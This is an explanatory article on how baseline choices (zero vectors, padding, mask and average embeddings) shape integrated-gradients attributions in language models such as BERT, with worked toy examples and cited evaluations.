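# Choosing baselines for attribution in language models

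## What is a baseline, and why does an attribution need one?

Attribution methods explain individual outputs of a machine learning model. An attribution is a number that measures how much one piece of the input, such as a pixel, a column of a table, or a word, contributed to the output. Most of these methods compare the model's output on the real input with its output on a baseline, a second input that ideally carries no information, and divide the difference among the input's pieces.

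Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The resulting classifier labels "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. An attribution method gives each of the five words a score for its contribution to that label. One would expect "confusing" to count towards "negative" and "fun" to count against it, and the ranking that Lu treats as correct does put "confusing" first and "fun" last. It also puts "plot" second, which few readers would have predicted.

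### From text to output

Before the classifier processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with an integer called its token id. The id has no meaning as a quantity and only selects a row of the embedding table, a table of numbers that the model learned in training. That row is the token embedding, a vector of typically several hundred numbers or more. A text of L tokens with d numbers each becomes an L × d block, which the layers of the network turn into an output, here a score for "negative".

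Many attribution methods rely on gradients, which measure how the output changes when one number in the input changes by a tiny amount. Token ids are whole numbers and can't change by tiny amounts, so these methods operate on the token embeddings, where every entry can take any value. They produce one number per entry, and the user has to combine these into one score per token. Adding them up keeps the sign. *DBR* (2025), a paper on stopping language models from relying on superficial cues, instead takes the length of each token's vector of attributions. A length is never negative, so this score doesn't show whether a word counts for or against the prediction.

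### Why the gradient alone will not do

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, the method at the centre of this subject. The paper starts from how people assign blame. To hold a cause responsible for something, we imagine the situation without it, and the baseline represents that imagined situation. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) compares attribution to the speed of a car, which has no meaning until we decide what counts as standing still.

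One might hope to skip the comparison and just read off the gradient at the real input. Sundararajan and colleagues give a small function on which this fails:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so a pure gradient method gives x no credit, although only x could have raised the output from 0 to 1. Real networks flatten out in the same way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), which tests baselines on an image classifier, tracks the score for the correct class as the input changes from the baseline to the photograph. The score rises sharply early on and then hardly changes.

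### Integrated gradients, term by term

Integrated gradients avoids the flat spot by collecting gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here F is the model's output, a single number such as the score for "negative". The real input is x, the baseline is x′, and i indexes one entry. As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The derivative is the slope of the output with respect to entry i at each point on that line, and the integral averages these slopes. The attribution for entry i is this average slope multiplied by the factor in front, which is the change in entry i from baseline to input.

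For the function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from baseline to input and 0 over the second half, so it averages one half. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the increase in the output.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

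With m steps, the approximation computes the gradient at the point k/m of the way along the line for each k from 1 to m, averages the results and multiplies by the distance. On the toy function (counting the slope at the kink as zero), ten steps give 0.8 and a hundred give 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5 per cent of the integral, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation system, which was highly nonlinear.

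With a single step (m = 1), the formula gives 0 on the toy function. If the baseline is also all zeros, the formula reduces to the input times its gradient, which is a popular attribution method. Cui and Fan point out that people who use this method are using a baseline, even if they don't know it.

### Completeness

The attributions of integrated gradients add up to the difference between two outputs:

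$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in height. Completeness also provides a check on the arithmetic, since a sum far from that difference means the calculation used too few steps.

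It is no test of the baseline, however. The equation holds for any x′ whatsoever, a sensible one or a ridiculous one. The other formal properties that speak for the method do not help either. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post in which the AI safety organisation defends integrated gradients for use on the inner layers of a network, lists five requirements that together single out the method, and then concedes that the baseline remains a free choice which its researchers have no principled way to make. (A commenter under the post doubted that completeness is worth having in the first place. The reply was that numbers without some such bound hardly deserve the name of attributions.)

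### One model, one input, two baselines

How much hangs on this free choice is easiest to see in a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that each token embedding is a single number, that the review consists of the two tokens "fun" and "slow", with embeddings 2 and −1, and that the model computes a score for positive sentiment:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + 2x_2$$

The review scores 4 − 2 = 2, which is mildly positive. The slope is 2 everywhere, so each attribution is twice the difference between the token's embedding and the baseline. We can compare an all-zero baseline with one that puts a filler token, whose embedding is −2, in both positions.

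| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution of "fun" | Attribution of "slow" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| (−2, −2) | −8 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Completeness holds in both rows, since 2 − 0 = 2 and 2 − (−8) = 10. Yet "slow" lowers the score in the first row and raises it in the second. Both results are correct because the baselines differ. The first row compares "slow" with zero, and the second compares it with a filler token that the model happens to score even lower. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that the baseline determines what the attribution measures.

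The same thing happens with tabular data. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) take a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, and compare everyone with a row of zeros. Reversing the coding of gender changes the attribution for being male from 0 to −10, because zero now stands for the other gender, even though the model is adjusted to keep every prediction the same. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) ask that a method give temperature the same attribution in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Integrated gradients can do this if the baseline is converted along with the data. The problem arises when someone uses zero by habit, without considering what it represents in the chosen units.

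### The two demands of 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline where the model's output is near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the output being explained and readers can interpret them without considering the baseline. They say the baseline should also convey "a complete absence of signal", so that the attributions reflect only the input.

The first demand is not enough on its own. In the toy model, the baseline (1, −1) also has an output of zero, and the attributions again sum to 2, but now "fun" gets 2 and "slow" gets 0. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a very slight change to a photograph of a microscope can produce an image that scores zero for "elephant". As a baseline, this image would meet the first demand, but the attributions could pick up artefacts of the alteration.

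The requirement that a baseline's output be near zero also needs care with a sentiment classifier. With a thousand possible labels, a model can give each one a probability close to zero when the input contains no evidence for any of them. With two labels the probabilities must sum to one, so a baseline with a near-zero probability of "negative" is one the model confidently classifies as positive, and a neutral baseline would have a probability of one half. The requirement makes more sense for the raw score, before the model converts it into a probability, and *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) states it in that form.

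Cui and Fan want to drop the first demand. Their example is DETR, a model that finds objects in pictures and outputs a box and a class score for each. DETR still outputs boxes and scores for a completely black image, and the box coordinates have no reason to be near zero. They propose choosing the baseline by looking only at the input, and accepting that the attributions explain a difference between two outputs. This is consistent with completeness, which only guarantees that the attributions add up to such a difference. The attributions do become less convenient to read, because a reader who sees that "slow" got +2 has to know what it was compared with. Their rule also doesn't resolve the second demand, since they allow any baseline the user likes and recommend black for images.

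Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for vision models because it is a valid input that shows no objects and that people would call empty. They say an image of random noise would also qualify, but black may give cleaner pictures of edges. For text, they recommend the all-zero embedding. Training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so a zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. They used this baseline on a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. The attributions picked out "how many" as a sign of a numeric answer, and also showed that the model wrongly treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

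They admit that the zero vector "does not correspond to a valid input" for a text model. A camera could produce a black image, but no ordinary text turns into a block of zeros, because the tokenizer can only select rows in the embedding table. The argument from short vectors is about a tendency among real words, so it doesn't show how the network responds to a vector with no length.

### Black pixels

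Even in vision, the favourable case, the standard baseline of a black image can hide important pixels. The factor (x_i − x′_i) in the formula is zero wherever the input equals the baseline, so a black pixel gets zero attribution no matter how much the model depends on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, where the attributions leave out the black parts of the whale. A baseline of any other single colour hides the pixels of that colour instead.

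The article adds a thought experiment in which a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is zero. Against an all-zero baseline, blood sugar gets no attribution, although that level would be fatal. Geiger and colleagues found the same problem in real pressure recordings of the oesophagus, where disease can show up as missing pressure, which the recording encodes as low values. A zero baseline removes the attribution where the disease appears. They conclude that in medicine a baseline should not only produce a weak output but also be a plausible healthy version of the same patient's image.

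A black baseline can be defended on the grounds that a missing feature should get no attribution. Users sometimes exploit this on purpose. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) keeps a text model's start, separator and padding tokens the same in the baseline as in the input so that they score zero. But the black of the whale is not missing. The value 0 can mean either "nothing here" or "something black here", and the formula treats both the same way. Other image baselines have their own drawbacks. A picture as far as possible from the input in every pixel avoids this problem but contains a lot of information about the input, and a blurred copy favours fine detail over smooth areas.

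### Methods that remove instead of integrate

Methods that don't use gradients face the same choice. Many of them remove part of the input and measure how the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, count 26 such methods, including the widely used SHAP and LIME. Several rest on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each player with the average of what they add on joining every possible group of the others. In text, the players are tokens, and leaving one out is difficult because deleting it shifts the remaining words and produces a different sentence. Most methods therefore replace the token instead. In the version that Sundararajan and Najmi favour, the replacement is the baseline's value. Lu shows that replacing a token with another word can introduce a new signal. The classifier gives "plot is fun but brief" a 3 per cent probability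 of being negative, but this rises to 51 per cent when "practice" replaces "plot". Chen and colleagues warn that a neutral, uninformative baseline "may not exist".

### Models that compare two texts

A sentiment classifier takes one text, but search engines and many other systems measure how similar two texts are, often with a sentence encoder, also called a Siamese encoder. It maps each text separately to a single vector, the sentence embedding, and computes a similarity score from the two vectors. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) extends integrated gradients to these models and gives an attribution for each pair of tokens, one from each text.

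The simplest score is the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 12 + 12 = 24. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so that only their directions count:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Both vectors in the example have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1, and it is 1 when the vectors point the same way. It is undefined if either vector is all zeros, because that vector's length is zero.

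## Why is there no token that means "nothing"?

People who call a text input neutral may mean that its sentence embedding is all zero, that its token embeddings are all zero, or that the model's output on it favours no answer. With a black image, the input is zero and the model's output is close to undecided, but a text that meets one of these three conditions need not meet the others.

We can show this with a very small model. Suppose a text has one token, whose embedding is a pair of numbers. The encoder adds a learned offset of (1, 0) to get the sentence embedding s, and a classifier computes the score s₁ − s₂ + 1. A positive score means "positive review", a negative score means "negative review", and zero favours neither.

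| Token embedding | Sentence embedding | Score | What is neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | the token embedding |
| (0, 2) | (1, 2) | 0 | the output |
| (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | the sentence embedding |

Each row is neutral in only one sense, so none of the three senses implies another. They differ because of the offset (1, 0) and the constant 1. Without these constants, a zero token embedding would give zeros throughout the network, but most real networks contain many such constants.

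Which sense matters depends on the output we want to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a near-zero score, which is a condition on the output, but the all-zero embedding they recommend for text is neutral in the first sense. For a model that compares two texts with a dot product, the sentence embedding matters most, because a zero vector has a dot product of zero with every vector.

### Token ids are labels

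*Embedding*, a documentation page for the PyTorch programming library, shows how a model looks up token ids in an embedding table, using an example with ten rows of three numbers each. Id 2 selects (−0.64, 0.07, 0.70) and id 4 selects (1.50, 1.34, −0.97). The midpoint of these vectors is (0.43, 0.71, −0.14), but id 3 selects (0.44, −0.40, 0.94). The order of the ids carries no information about the vectors, and id 0 is just the label of the first row.

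Integrated gradients needs a path from baseline to input, and that path can't run between ids. The documentation of PyHealth, a library for models of medical records, gives an example in which id 245 stands for type 2 diabetes and id 0 for padding, the filler that makes records equally long. Four equal steps from 0 to 245 pass through 61.25, 122.5 and 183.75, but the embedding table has no row 61.25. Rounding to 61 wouldn't help, because row 61 belongs to an unrelated diagnosis.

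The path therefore runs through the space of token embeddings, but almost all of that space is empty. The embedding table in PaddleNLP's standard BERT model has 30,522 rows of 768 numbers, and each row is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A point halfway between "fun" and the baseline almost certainly isn't the embedding of any token. The later layers can compute an output for any vector, but they received only vectors from the table during training.

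Integrated gradients moves all the words along this path at once. Enguehard (2023) warns in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that the half-changed words may form a sentence with no clear meaning, or with a different meaning from the original. His variant moves one word at a time and leaves the others unchanged.

### Zeros as ids and zeros as vectors

Image baselines are literally zeros, but a text baseline filled with zeros is not a zero vector if those zeros are token ids. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for text classification on the IMDB dataset*, a tutorial from a maker of machine learning software, uses "a sequence of zeros" as its default baseline. These zeros are ids, and id 0 stands for padding in this tutorial. The tutorial warns that the right id depends on the tokenizer and tells users to check it.

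The model therefore receives row 0 of its embedding table, repeated a hundred times. The tutorial's model is a small network that classifies film reviews and represents each token with 50 numbers. Its code cuts longer reviews to 100 tokens and pads shorter ones with id 0, without masking the padding, so training adjusts row 0 like any word's row. If short reviews in the data tend to be positive or negative, the network can learn that from the padding. A baseline of "zeros" here therefore amounts to an extremely short review.

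PyHealth's source code has a similar mismatch. A comment in one example calls the default a "zero baseline", but for medical codes the program fills the baseline with ones. Id 1 is the unknown token, which stands for any code missing from the vocabulary. Another example in the same file does build a baseline of zeros, but the program looks these up as ids and gets the padding row. A user who wants actual zero vectors has to insert them after the lookup.

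### Is the padding row zero?

Padding is the obvious candidate for a token that means nothing. In PyTorch, its row in the embedding table starts as zeros if the programmer specifies the padding id, and the lookup sends no gradient to that row, so it stays as it is. But the zeros are only a starting value, and PyTorch's documentation shows how to overwrite them with ones. In the forum thread *After changing weight of the nn.Embedding*, a user filled the whole table with random numbers and found that the padding row had changed too. The answer was to set it back to zero by hand.

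BERT's padding row is not zero. In another thread, *BERT embeddings for padding token not 0?*, a user printed the first and last three of its 768 entries:

$$(-0.0102,\ -0.0614,\ -0.0264,\ \ldots,\ -0.0198,\ -0.0371,\ -0.0097)$$

These are about as large as the entries printed for real tokens in the same text. If the other 762 are similar, the vector has a length of about 0.9, though this is a crude estimate from six numbers. An untrained BERT with the same settings has zeros in that row, so it is unclear where the numbers came from.

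The explanation offered in the thread is weight tying. BERT learns by guessing missing words, and to score its guesses it needs a second table with one row per token. In BERT, the input table does both jobs, which Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives as the default setting. The lookup may leave the padding row alone, but the scoring doesn't. Suppose the network has produced a vector h at the place of the missing word, and u_v is the row for token v. Leaving aside some constants, the model's probability for v is

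$$p_v = \frac{e^{u_v \cdot h}}{\sum_w e^{u_w \cdot h}}$$

Training lowers the loss −log p for the correct token. For every other token v, the gradient of this loss with respect to its row is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial u_v} = p_v\, h$$

Since p_v is never exactly zero, every guess moves the padding row slightly away from h. The user who asked the question concluded that the row changes because padding could be the next token to predict. The formula shows that padding never has to be the right answer, or even appear in the data. That fits a report in *Help understanding padding in language model learner*, where a padding row changed during training although no batch contained padding. (Google trained the original BERT with its own code, so its padding row may never have been zero to begin with.)

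Enguehard calls the padding embedding untrained and writes it as a vector of zeros, but the printout shows that BERT's isn't zero. "Untrained" is right about the input side, because the model never reads this vector in normal use. However, training still changes the row through the scoring side, where it makes padding an unlikely guess. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a paper on finding tokens that hardly occurred in training, reports that such tokens end up pointing in a similar direction in the scoring table. A padding row in a tied table would plausibly do the same.

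Enguehard's actual objection still holds after these corrections. He argues that the padding embedding could lie arbitrarily close to some words and far from others, which would distort the explanation, and that text has no equivalent of the guarantee a black image provides. Nothing in BERT's training pushes the padding embedding towards a point equally far from all words. He recommends the mask token instead, because training has at least taught the model to treat it as a gap.

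### Rows that really are close to zero

Some recent models do have token embeddings very near zero. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, checked 291 published language models for embedding rows shorter than one millionth, counting only rows whose ids the tokenizer can produce from text. None of the 101 models with tied input and output tables had such rows, but 67 of the 190 with separate tables did, including Llama-3.1-8B.

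These rows shrink because of weight decay, a routine part of training that multiplies the weights by a number slightly below one at every step. Words that occur in the text receive gradients that counteract the shrinking. If a token never occurs, its input row gets no gradient, and after T steps its length is

$$\lVert e_v^{(T)} \rVert = \lVert e_v^{(0)} \rVert \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - \eta_t \lambda)$$

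where η_t is the learning rate at step t and λ the strength of the decay. For OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model whose training data is public, the learning rate peaked at 0.0004 and λ was 0.1. Even the strongest step therefore only multiplies a row by 0.99996, but over the whole run this takes a vector of length 1 down to a few trillionths. Liu and colleagues found 251 near-zero rows in the model, and 250 of them had lengths between 3.2 and 3.5 trillionths. None of the 251 tokens turned up in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data. The tokens that did turn up had lengths between 0.11 and 0.60.

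A row this small is a zero vector for most purposes, but it still doesn't mean "nothing". In the models that Liu and colleagues examined, these rows belong to pieces of Telugu and Basque words, Mongolian words in Cyrillic script, fragments of program code, and tags that mark the turns of a chat. These strings have ordinary meanings to a reader, but the model never learned those meanings on the input side.

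Even a token with a specific function can have an embedding of exact zeros. In *zero embedding for token_id == 1*, the user poedator warned that a small Llama model and a larger model in the same family have an all-zero embedding for the token that marks the start of a text. This caused a bug in the surrounding software, which miscounted how much text the model had stored because it looked for nonzero values.

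This also complicates Sundararajan and colleagues' 2017 argument for the zero vector, which was that unimportant words tend to have short embeddings. *BPE Gets Picky* (2024), a paper on building better vocabularies, plots embedding length against token frequency and finds two groups of short vectors. One group is the most frequent tokens, which the paper takes to be general-purpose tokens that fit many contexts, and this agrees with the 2017 argument. The other is rare tokens, which the model may not have learned properly. *Fishing for Magikarp* uses short input vectors as a warning sign for this problem in models with separate input and output tables. Length alone therefore doesn't settle whether the zero vector, as the limit of ever shorter vectors, means "unimportant" or "unknown".

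### A zero vector does not stay zero

Suppose that we ignore the table and insert zero vectors directly after the lookup. In BERT, the model then adds two more vectors to each token embedding. One encodes the token's position, with a separate learned vector for each of 512 positions, and the other encodes which of two text segments the token belongs to. After that comes layer normalisation, which rescales the sum:

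$$x_t = e_t + p_t + s_t, \qquad h_t = \gamma \odot \frac{x_t - \mu_t}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta$$

Here e_t is the embedding of the token at position t, p_t is the position vector, and s_t is the segment vector. μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x_t, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The result is multiplied entry by entry (⊙) by the learned scale γ, and the learned offset β is then added.

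With e_t = 0, the position and segment vectors remain, and normalisation makes them bigger. In an example with four-entry vectors, the position vector is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), there is no segment vector, γ is 1 everywhere and β = (0, 0, 0.5, 0). With a zero token embedding, the sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Dividing by 0.1 gives (1, −1, 1, −1), and adding the offset β gives (1, −1, 1.5, −1). A real word with the embedding (0.3, 0.5, −0.5, −0.3) gives the sum (0.4, 0.4, −0.4, −0.4), which ends up as (1, 1, −0.5, −1). The two results are of similar size, so the zero embedding still produces a full-strength signal about position. Even if the sum x_t were exactly zero, the offset β would remain.

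*Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) shows how persistent such fixed components can be. In 96.6 per cent of 3.68 million vectors from BERT's layers after the input, the smallest of the 768 entries was number 557, whatever the word. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, has a similar fixed peak at entry 588. The network therefore still produces vectors with strong features of their own, whatever token embedding the baseline uses.

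Normalisation also weakens the idea that a shorter vector means less. In a model with 768 entries per token, *Traveling Words* (2023) found an average embedding length of 3.96. Before the learned scale and offset are applied, normalisation stretches vectors to a length of about 27.7 (the square root of 768) and barely changes their direction. If a model normalises the token embedding on its own, an embedding scaled to half its length comes out almost the same as the full one, and most of the change along the path from zero to the full embedding happens close to zero.

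There is an exception, at least on paper. Many recent decoders, models that write text from left to right, use a simpler normalisation that Liu and colleagues give as

$$\tilde{h} = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\lVert h \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}} \odot w$$

with d for the number of entries and w for a learned scale. It has no offset, so zero goes in and zero comes out. If such a model also encodes positions without adding a vector and has no constants anywhere else, an input made entirely of zeros stays zero through every layer. All tokens then get the same score, and the model predicts each one with equal probability. That would be neutral both at the input and at the output. But the marker that begins the text has to be zero as well, because otherwise attention copies information from it to the later positions. No training text looks like this, and tiny changes near that point can produce enormous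 gradients.

Whichever token fills the baseline, the baseline must have as many positions as the input, because integrated gradients subtracts one from the other entry by entry. A review of five tokens gets a baseline of five vectors, and one of 200 tokens gets 200. If a model has learned that long reviews tend to be negative, the review's length affects both outputs in the difference F(x) − F(x′), and the method doesn't attribute that effect to any word.

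Some baselines deliberately keep more of the input than its length. For their translation system, Sundararajan and colleagues set every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers, so the markers get zero attribution. This baseline represents a sentence of the same length with blanks between its markers, and whether that counts as "no information" depends on what one wants to explain.

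### What the attention mask changes

When a model processes several texts together, it fills out the shorter ones with padding tokens and hides these with an attention mask, a list with a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each padding token. In attention, each position takes a weighted average of information from the others, and the mask sets the weight of each padding token to zero. If three positions would each get a weight of 1/3, hiding one changes the weights to 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

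A user in *The (hidden) meaning behind the embedding of the padding token?* reasoned that padding embeddings therefore never interfere with the model's computation. That's right in ordinary use, which is why padding looks attractive as a baseline. But when padding is used as a baseline, it replaces the words, and the mask marks those positions as real.

Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a tutorial with BERT-style classifiers, calls padding "a neutral token" and uses it to build baselines. One of its examples is "I love you, I like you", which has nine tokens, including a marker at each end, and is padded to 256 positions. To make the baseline, the code replaces the seven tokens between the markers with padding but keeps the attention mask of the original text. The mask hides the 247 padding tokens at the end but not the seven new ones, so the network takes information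 from those seven as if they were words. A model trained with masked padding was never trained on visible padding. PyHealth also computes its mask from the input rather than the baseline.

It would seem better to compute a new mask for the baseline, so that the padding stays hidden. This doesn't work with integrated gradients. Write F_m for the model's output under a mask m. Completeness holds for one fixed function, so the same mask has to apply along the whole path:

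$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F_m(x) - F_m(x')$$

If m is the mask of the original text, the padding is visible to the model. If m is the mask that hides the padding, it also hides the words that replace the padding further along the path. In BERT, the output then doesn't depend on those words, so each gets an attribution of zero. Switching masks partway along the path makes the output jump, and the sum of gradients doesn't include that jump, so the attributions no longer add up to the full difference in output. Methods that remove tokens without following a path avoid this problem because they only compare complete inputs. They can hide a token with the mask, so the model never has to process padding.

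## What do the zero vector, padding, mask and average embeddings each measure?

The usual substitutes for a neutral token share one recipe. The user picks a single vector b and puts it in the place of every word, often leaving the start and end markers as they are. The common choices for b are a vector of zeros, the embedding of the padding token, the embedding of the mask token, and the average of the whole embedding table. If we add up the entries of each token, integrated gradients gives token t the attribution

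$$A_t = (e_t - b)\cdot \bar g_t$$

where e_t is the token's embedding and ḡ_t is the average gradient with respect to it along the path. The choice of b matters twice. It sets the difference in the brackets, and it determines where the path runs and so which gradients enter the average.

The toy film-review model isolates the effect of the difference because its slope is 2 everywhere. Its score was 2x₁ + 2x₂, with embeddings of 2 for "fun", −1 for "slow" and −2 for padding. Suppose the mask token's embedding is 1 and the average embedding across the vocabulary is 0.5.

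| Substitute | b | Attribution of "fun" | Attribution of "slow" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Padding | −2 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Mask | 1 | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

"Fun" scores 6 more than "slow" in every row because changing the baseline shifts both attributions by the same amount. But ranking the words by absolute attribution puts "fun" first with zeros or padding, puts "slow" first with the mask, and gives a tie with the average. In a real network, the gradients differ between positions and along the path, so the signed ranking can change too.

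### The zero vector

With a zero-vector baseline, the formula reduces to e_t · ḡ_t, and the path scales the real text's embeddings without changing their direction. The attribution measures how the output changes as the embeddings grow from zero to full length. It doesn't compare the word with another word or with a gap in the sentence. This measure is reasonable for a network in which a shorter vector has less influence, but BERT's layer normalisation undoes much of the scaling.

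The zero vector is still in use. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) looks for the words that lead language models to recognise a text as part of a test. It prompts two Phi-3 models to label a text "Evaluation" or "Deployment", then attributes the difference between the two labels' scores using an all-zero baseline and 50 steps. It keeps only the attributions of the text, not those of the instructions. But the baseline also removes the instructions, so the model has no question to answer near the start of the path. The text's attributions therefore partly reflect the effect of introducing the text and instructions together. Keeping the instructions in the baseline would compare the same question with and without the text, which seems closer to the study's aim.

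*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no discernible pattern in integrated gradients attributions for a question-answering model, and speculated that a zero baseline doesn't suit word embeddings.

### Padding

A padding baseline replaces the words with padding that stays visible to the model. *Token Prediction as Implicit Classification to Identify LLM-Generated Text* (2023) uses one for a classifier that detects machine-written text. Its baseline consists only of padding tokens and is as long as the input, and the path between them has 100 steps. Attributions were large on clauses and repeated verbs, and the paper concludes that the classifier doesn't rely only on punctuation.

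Attributions with a padding baseline measure how the output differs from the model's output on a row of visible padding. If the embedding of a comma is close to the padding embedding, the difference between them, e_t − b, is small, so the comma tends to get little credit even if the classifier depends heavily on commas.

### The mask token

With the mask token as b, the attribution measures how much it matters that the position holds this particular word rather than an unknown one. Of the four baselines, only this one makes a comparison the model was trained on, at least if its training included filling in masked words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses the mask embedding for this reason, with a model trained by masking. It argues that swapping a word for a mask is an operation the model "has performed countless times during training", so the path follows a direction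 with a clear meaning.

The model sees both word and mask embeddings during training, but not the vectors on the path between them, such as one 40 per cent of the way from one to the other. The argument that the mask baseline is familiar to the model is therefore weaker between the ends of the path than at them. BERT's training also masked only a minority of the tokens in a text, so a text made entirely of masks is unusual too.

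In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) checked how close the model's output was to zero when the text contained only mask tokens or only padding tokens.

| Text made of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

Some of these values exceed 1, so they can't be probabilities and are presumably raw scores. From 25 tokens on, the mask's output is much closer to zero than padding's. At one token, the two outputs are nearly equal and neither is neutral. At ten tokens, the mask's output is still 0.48. This affects a lot of test data, because the sentences in SST2, a standard dataset taken from film reviews, average about 20 tokens, and many are shorter. Padding's output never falls below 0.69 and rises again at 100 tokens, so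 the same word in a longer review would be measured from a different starting point.

### The average embedding

The fourth substitute is the mean of all the rows in the embedding table. Suppose a vocabulary has two words, "good" with the embedding (1, 1) and "bad" with (−1, 1). The average is (0, 1), which is the component the two words share. Subtracting it from "good" leaves (1, 0), whereas subtracting zero would leave (1, 1) and give the word credit for a component that every word has. So attribution with the average as the baseline measures what sets a word apart from the rest of the vocabulary, which is arguably closer to what people want from attribution than what a zero baseline measures.

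Like the zero vector, the average embedding is not a real input. It weights every token in the embedding table equally, so a fragment of a rare word counts as much as "the". A model's output on a text filled with average embeddings could be anything. Using the average embedding as a baseline is different from averaging the attributions from many separate baselines, except in a linear model.

### A test with planted words

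It's hard to tell whether one baseline gives truer attributions than another on ordinary text, because nobody knows which words a classifier relies on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added examples with special tokens that decide the label, so that they knew which tokens mattered. They did this for SST2, the longer film reviews of IMDB, and Wikipedia comments labelled by people as toxic or not, making each dataset 20 per cent larger. A single token decides the label under the simplest rule. Under another, the token counts only if a second special token is present, and under the last, the order of two tokens decides the label.

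BERT models trained on this data got at least 99.7 per cent of new planted examples right, while models trained on the original data got 50 per cent, which is chance. The first group of models must therefore be using the planted tokens. Precision is the share of a rule's k planted tokens that an attribution method puts in its top k. The table gives the precision of integrated gradients on BERT's raw score, averaged over the three rules.

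| Baseline | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Padding | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Mask | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

The mask scores highest on all three datasets, but its lead nearly disappears when the attributions explain the probability instead of the raw score. Its overall average then drops from 0.65 to 0.46, against 0.44 for zeros. Padding beats the mask in one case, the single-token rule on SST2, with a precision of 0.79 against 0.71. The best method in the test ranked tokens by the length of the plain gradient and used no baseline. It was clearly better at finding a planted word in BERT, reaching 0.87 or more in all nine combinations of rule and dataset, but its scores have no sign and don't add up to a meaningful total.

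On BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline scored the same as gradient times input, to two decimals, in all nine combinations, whether the path had 100 steps or 1,000. Such close agreement is surprising in so nonlinear a network, and each figure comes from a single trained model. If the result holds, integrating along the path from zero was no better than using one gradient at the input.

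Zeros did much better on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. Their average precision was 0.88, compared with 0.84 for the unknown token and 0.82 for padding. A standard LSTM adds no position vectors and has no layer normalisation, so a zero embedding is still all zeros when the network processes it. This suggests that the advice Sundararajan and colleagues gave in 2017 may have been sound for some older networks but less so for the transformers that replaced them.

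Bastings and colleagues also compared replacement tokens for LIME, a method that removes random subsets of words and fits a simple model to the results. The unknown token often did better than the mask. For the SST2 rule that requires a second token, precision was 0.88 with the unknown token and 0.62 with the mask. They suspect that fine-tuning is responsible, because mask tokens appear in BERT's pretraining but not in fine-tuning, while unknown tokens do appear in fine-tuning.

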